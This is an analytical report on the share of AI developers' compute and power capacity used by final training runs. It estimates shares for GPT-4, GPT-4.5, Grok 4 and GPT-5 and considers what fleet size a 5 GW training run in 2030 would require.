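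OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put this at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or about 7% of its total compute spending. GPT-4.5 alone accounted for about 6% of total compute spending. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that a model generates) and models that OpenAI never released.

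The spending figures come from investor documents of September 2024, so those for the last quarter of that year are projections. If OpenAI spread its research cost over three years instead of two, the final runs would still be about 8% of R&D.

Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Only MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. That share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12%.

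Denain and Wu caution that shares of spending differ from shares of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of useful computation is probably higher than 10%. The spending share is the better guide to power, because a developer has to power a chip whether or not it is working efficiently.

OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

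### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Serving customers took about 40% in 2025, so Anthropic's rapid revenue growth has not crowded out research.

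In September 2026, Anthropic also published a snapshot of how it divides its R&D compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% in the week of 13 to 20 July. Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-led research. A post on a Korean developer forum, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes it as safety's share of that AI-led research. The snapshot doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, so it can't be used to calculate either share for a run.

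At Google and Meta, much of the fleet isn't available for frontier models. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and business users of Gemini. Google DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. In mid-2025, by outside estimates, Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since given frontier AI higher priority, so that split is probably out of date.

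### Capacity shares of individual runs

Training GPT-4 required about 20 MW, which may have been half of OpenAI's power at the time. OpenAI finished the run in August 2022, and its fleet would have had about 40 MW in the middle of that year if it was already tripling annually. By the end of 2023, the fleet had grown to 0.2 GW, and 20 MW was only 10% of it. The growth rate before 2023 is a guess, but a high share is plausible because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT and had few users to serve.

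Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would have needed 60 to 150 MW at 1.5 kW per chip. OpenAI had about 0.35 GW in mid-2024, so the run used 17 to 43% of its capacity. Taking middle values, the run used 27% of capacity for four months, or about 9% of the year's capacity. The estimate from spending data was 6%, which is reasonably close given how many assumptions both estimates need.

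**Grok 4.** The training run needed between 110 and 300 MW. Besides the 300 MW at Memphis, xAI used some smaller sites and rented capacity. If these provided 50,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each, and if Colossus 2 was not yet contributing, xAI's total capacity was 375 to 525 MW. In that case, the run used 21 to 80% of the total, and at least 57% if it used the whole Memphis site.

Training GPT-5 took roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the estimate that it used a fifth of Grok 3's compute. Doing this in 100 days on H100s, in a 16-bit format at 30% utilisation, requires about 40 MW. OpenAI had about 1.1 GW in mid-2025, so the run used around 4% of its power, or perhaps 8% if slow text generation in reinforcement learning doubled the requirement.

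Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. By the earlier calculations, a 2026 run of that size would draw 21 to 58 MW over 100 days, depending on the chips, the number format and the amount of RL. That is 0.7 to 2% of the capacity of a 3 GW fleet.

| Run | Power of the run | Power of the fleet | Capacity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 20 MW | about 40 MW | about 50% |
| GPT-4.5, 2024 | 60–150 MW | about 350 MW | 17–43% |
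| Grok 4, 2025 | 110–300 MW | 375–525 MW | 21–80% |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 40–80 MW | about 1,100 MW | 4–8% |
| 10^26 FLOP, 2026 | 21–58 MW | about 3,000 MW | 0.7–2% |

The capacity share seems to have fallen a long way at OpenAI. The last row is less certain than it looks, because the developer could have trained faster. If the same run took ten days, it would use 7 to 19% of the fleet during that time, but its yearly share would still be only 0.2 to 0.5%. The row also describes a typical large run, which may not be a developer's largest. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the first Fable 5 model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a 16-bit format, which would need about 4% of a 3 GW fleet for 100 days.

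Even ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would take 2 to 5% of the year's capacity. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together took about 7%.

### What keeps the share low

Users expect an answer at any hour, so a developer can't move the chips that serve them to training for weeks without losing business. If a third of its chips serve users, a training run can use at most two thirds, even if all research stops. The limit is looser for a company with few customers, such as xAI in early 2025.

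Experiments are easier to postpone, but postponing them delays the next model. A developer that gave its whole research fleet to one run for 100 days would learn little during that time about how to train the model after it. Generating synthetic data also takes up chips, but a developer can do it in small batches at any site and at any time before the run.

The measured share depends on how a developer classifies RL, so two developers with identical runs could report very different amounts of training. The accounting system that Larsen and Dean propose, for example, counts the attempts a model generates during RL as internal inference, along with the work of coding agents.

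Some capacity is always idle, including spare machines, equipment under repair and new racks not yet in use. Larsen and Dean put the idle share at 7% in their hypothetical disclosure.

Many of a developer's remaining chips cannot easily join its largest run because they are at other sites or of a different type. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, which are hard to combine in one synchronised run because they differ in speed, memory and software. At the end of 2025, its largest block of one chip type was around 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 in Indiana. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had a million or more H100-equivalents in total, which would make this block at most about half.

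The largest single campuses are Abilene, with about 1.2 GW of facility power, and New Carlisle, with slightly more. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, a training run confined to one of these campuses can use at most about a quarter of either company's total power.

### The fleet behind a 5 GW run

A 5 GW training run in 2030 would be near the bottom of EPRI's forecast. The table shows how large the developer's fleet would be for three possible shares of its capacity used by the run. The growth rates use OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 as the baseline and cover the period to the beginning of 2030. The costs assume Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and facility power 30% above IT power.

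| Capacity share | Fleet | Growth in power per year | Yearly share of a 100-day run | Cost of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 GW | 2.3× | 2.7% | $1.5 trillion |
| 25% | 20 GW | 1.8× | 6.8% | $580 billion |
| 50% | 10 GW | 1.5× | 14% | $290 billion |

All three growth rates are below the threefold yearly growth OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI reaches about 12 GW by the end of 2027, as its internal forecast suggests, it will have enough power for the last row two years early. The first row is much harder to reach because one developer would need more than the roughly 30 GW that all the world's AI data centers had at the end of 2025.

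The 25% row is closest to OpenAI's past behaviour. Training GPT-4.5 used 6 to 9% of the company's 2024 compute. If a 100-day, 5 GW run used the same share of a developer's yearly compute, the developer's fleet would average 16 to 24 GW over the year.

If a 5 GW run used only 0.7 to 2% of its developer's fleet, the share estimated for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026, the fleet would need 250 to 700 GW, or a fifth to a half of all US generating capacity. A fleet that large is implausible, so a developer will train at 5 GW in 2030 only if it gives one run a much larger share of its fleet than Anthropic seems to have given most of its 2026 models. A developer with 20 GW might still keep to the 2026 shares and use only 140 to 400 MW for each run.

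### Why one run may never fill a campus

xAI built its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, to train Grok, and may have used all of it for Grok 4. Less than a year after that model's release, it agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI. A campus lasts much longer than a training run, so its owner has to find other work for it, and that work may pay better.

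A single training run can most easily fill a campus that has just opened and has no other work, but large campuses open one building at a time. New Carlisle's buildings are due to open over more than two years, and Anthropic has no reason to leave the early ones idle until the last is ready. A run that filled the finished campus would therefore have to displace the users and experiments already there. It would also need a network fast enough for the buildings to work as one cluster.

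Such a run would be expensive even for a developer that already had the chips. At $14 billion per gigawatt-year, 100 days at 1 GW would cost about $3.8 billion, ten times the estimate for GPT-4.5. The same money would pay for dozens of runs of 10^26 FLOP. A developer would choose the single large run only if it expected a much better model than it could get from improved methods or from more RL, which doesn't need to be on one campus.

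A developer could also use a whole 1 GW campus for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take about two days. Getting the result sooner might be worth such a brief interruption to other work. In 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned how to scale up the later stages of training. The 2 GW run that Anthropic forecast for 2027 would be much larger, taking over a third of a 5.5 GW fleet. New Carlisle is not due to reach its full 2.3 GW of facility power until March 2028.
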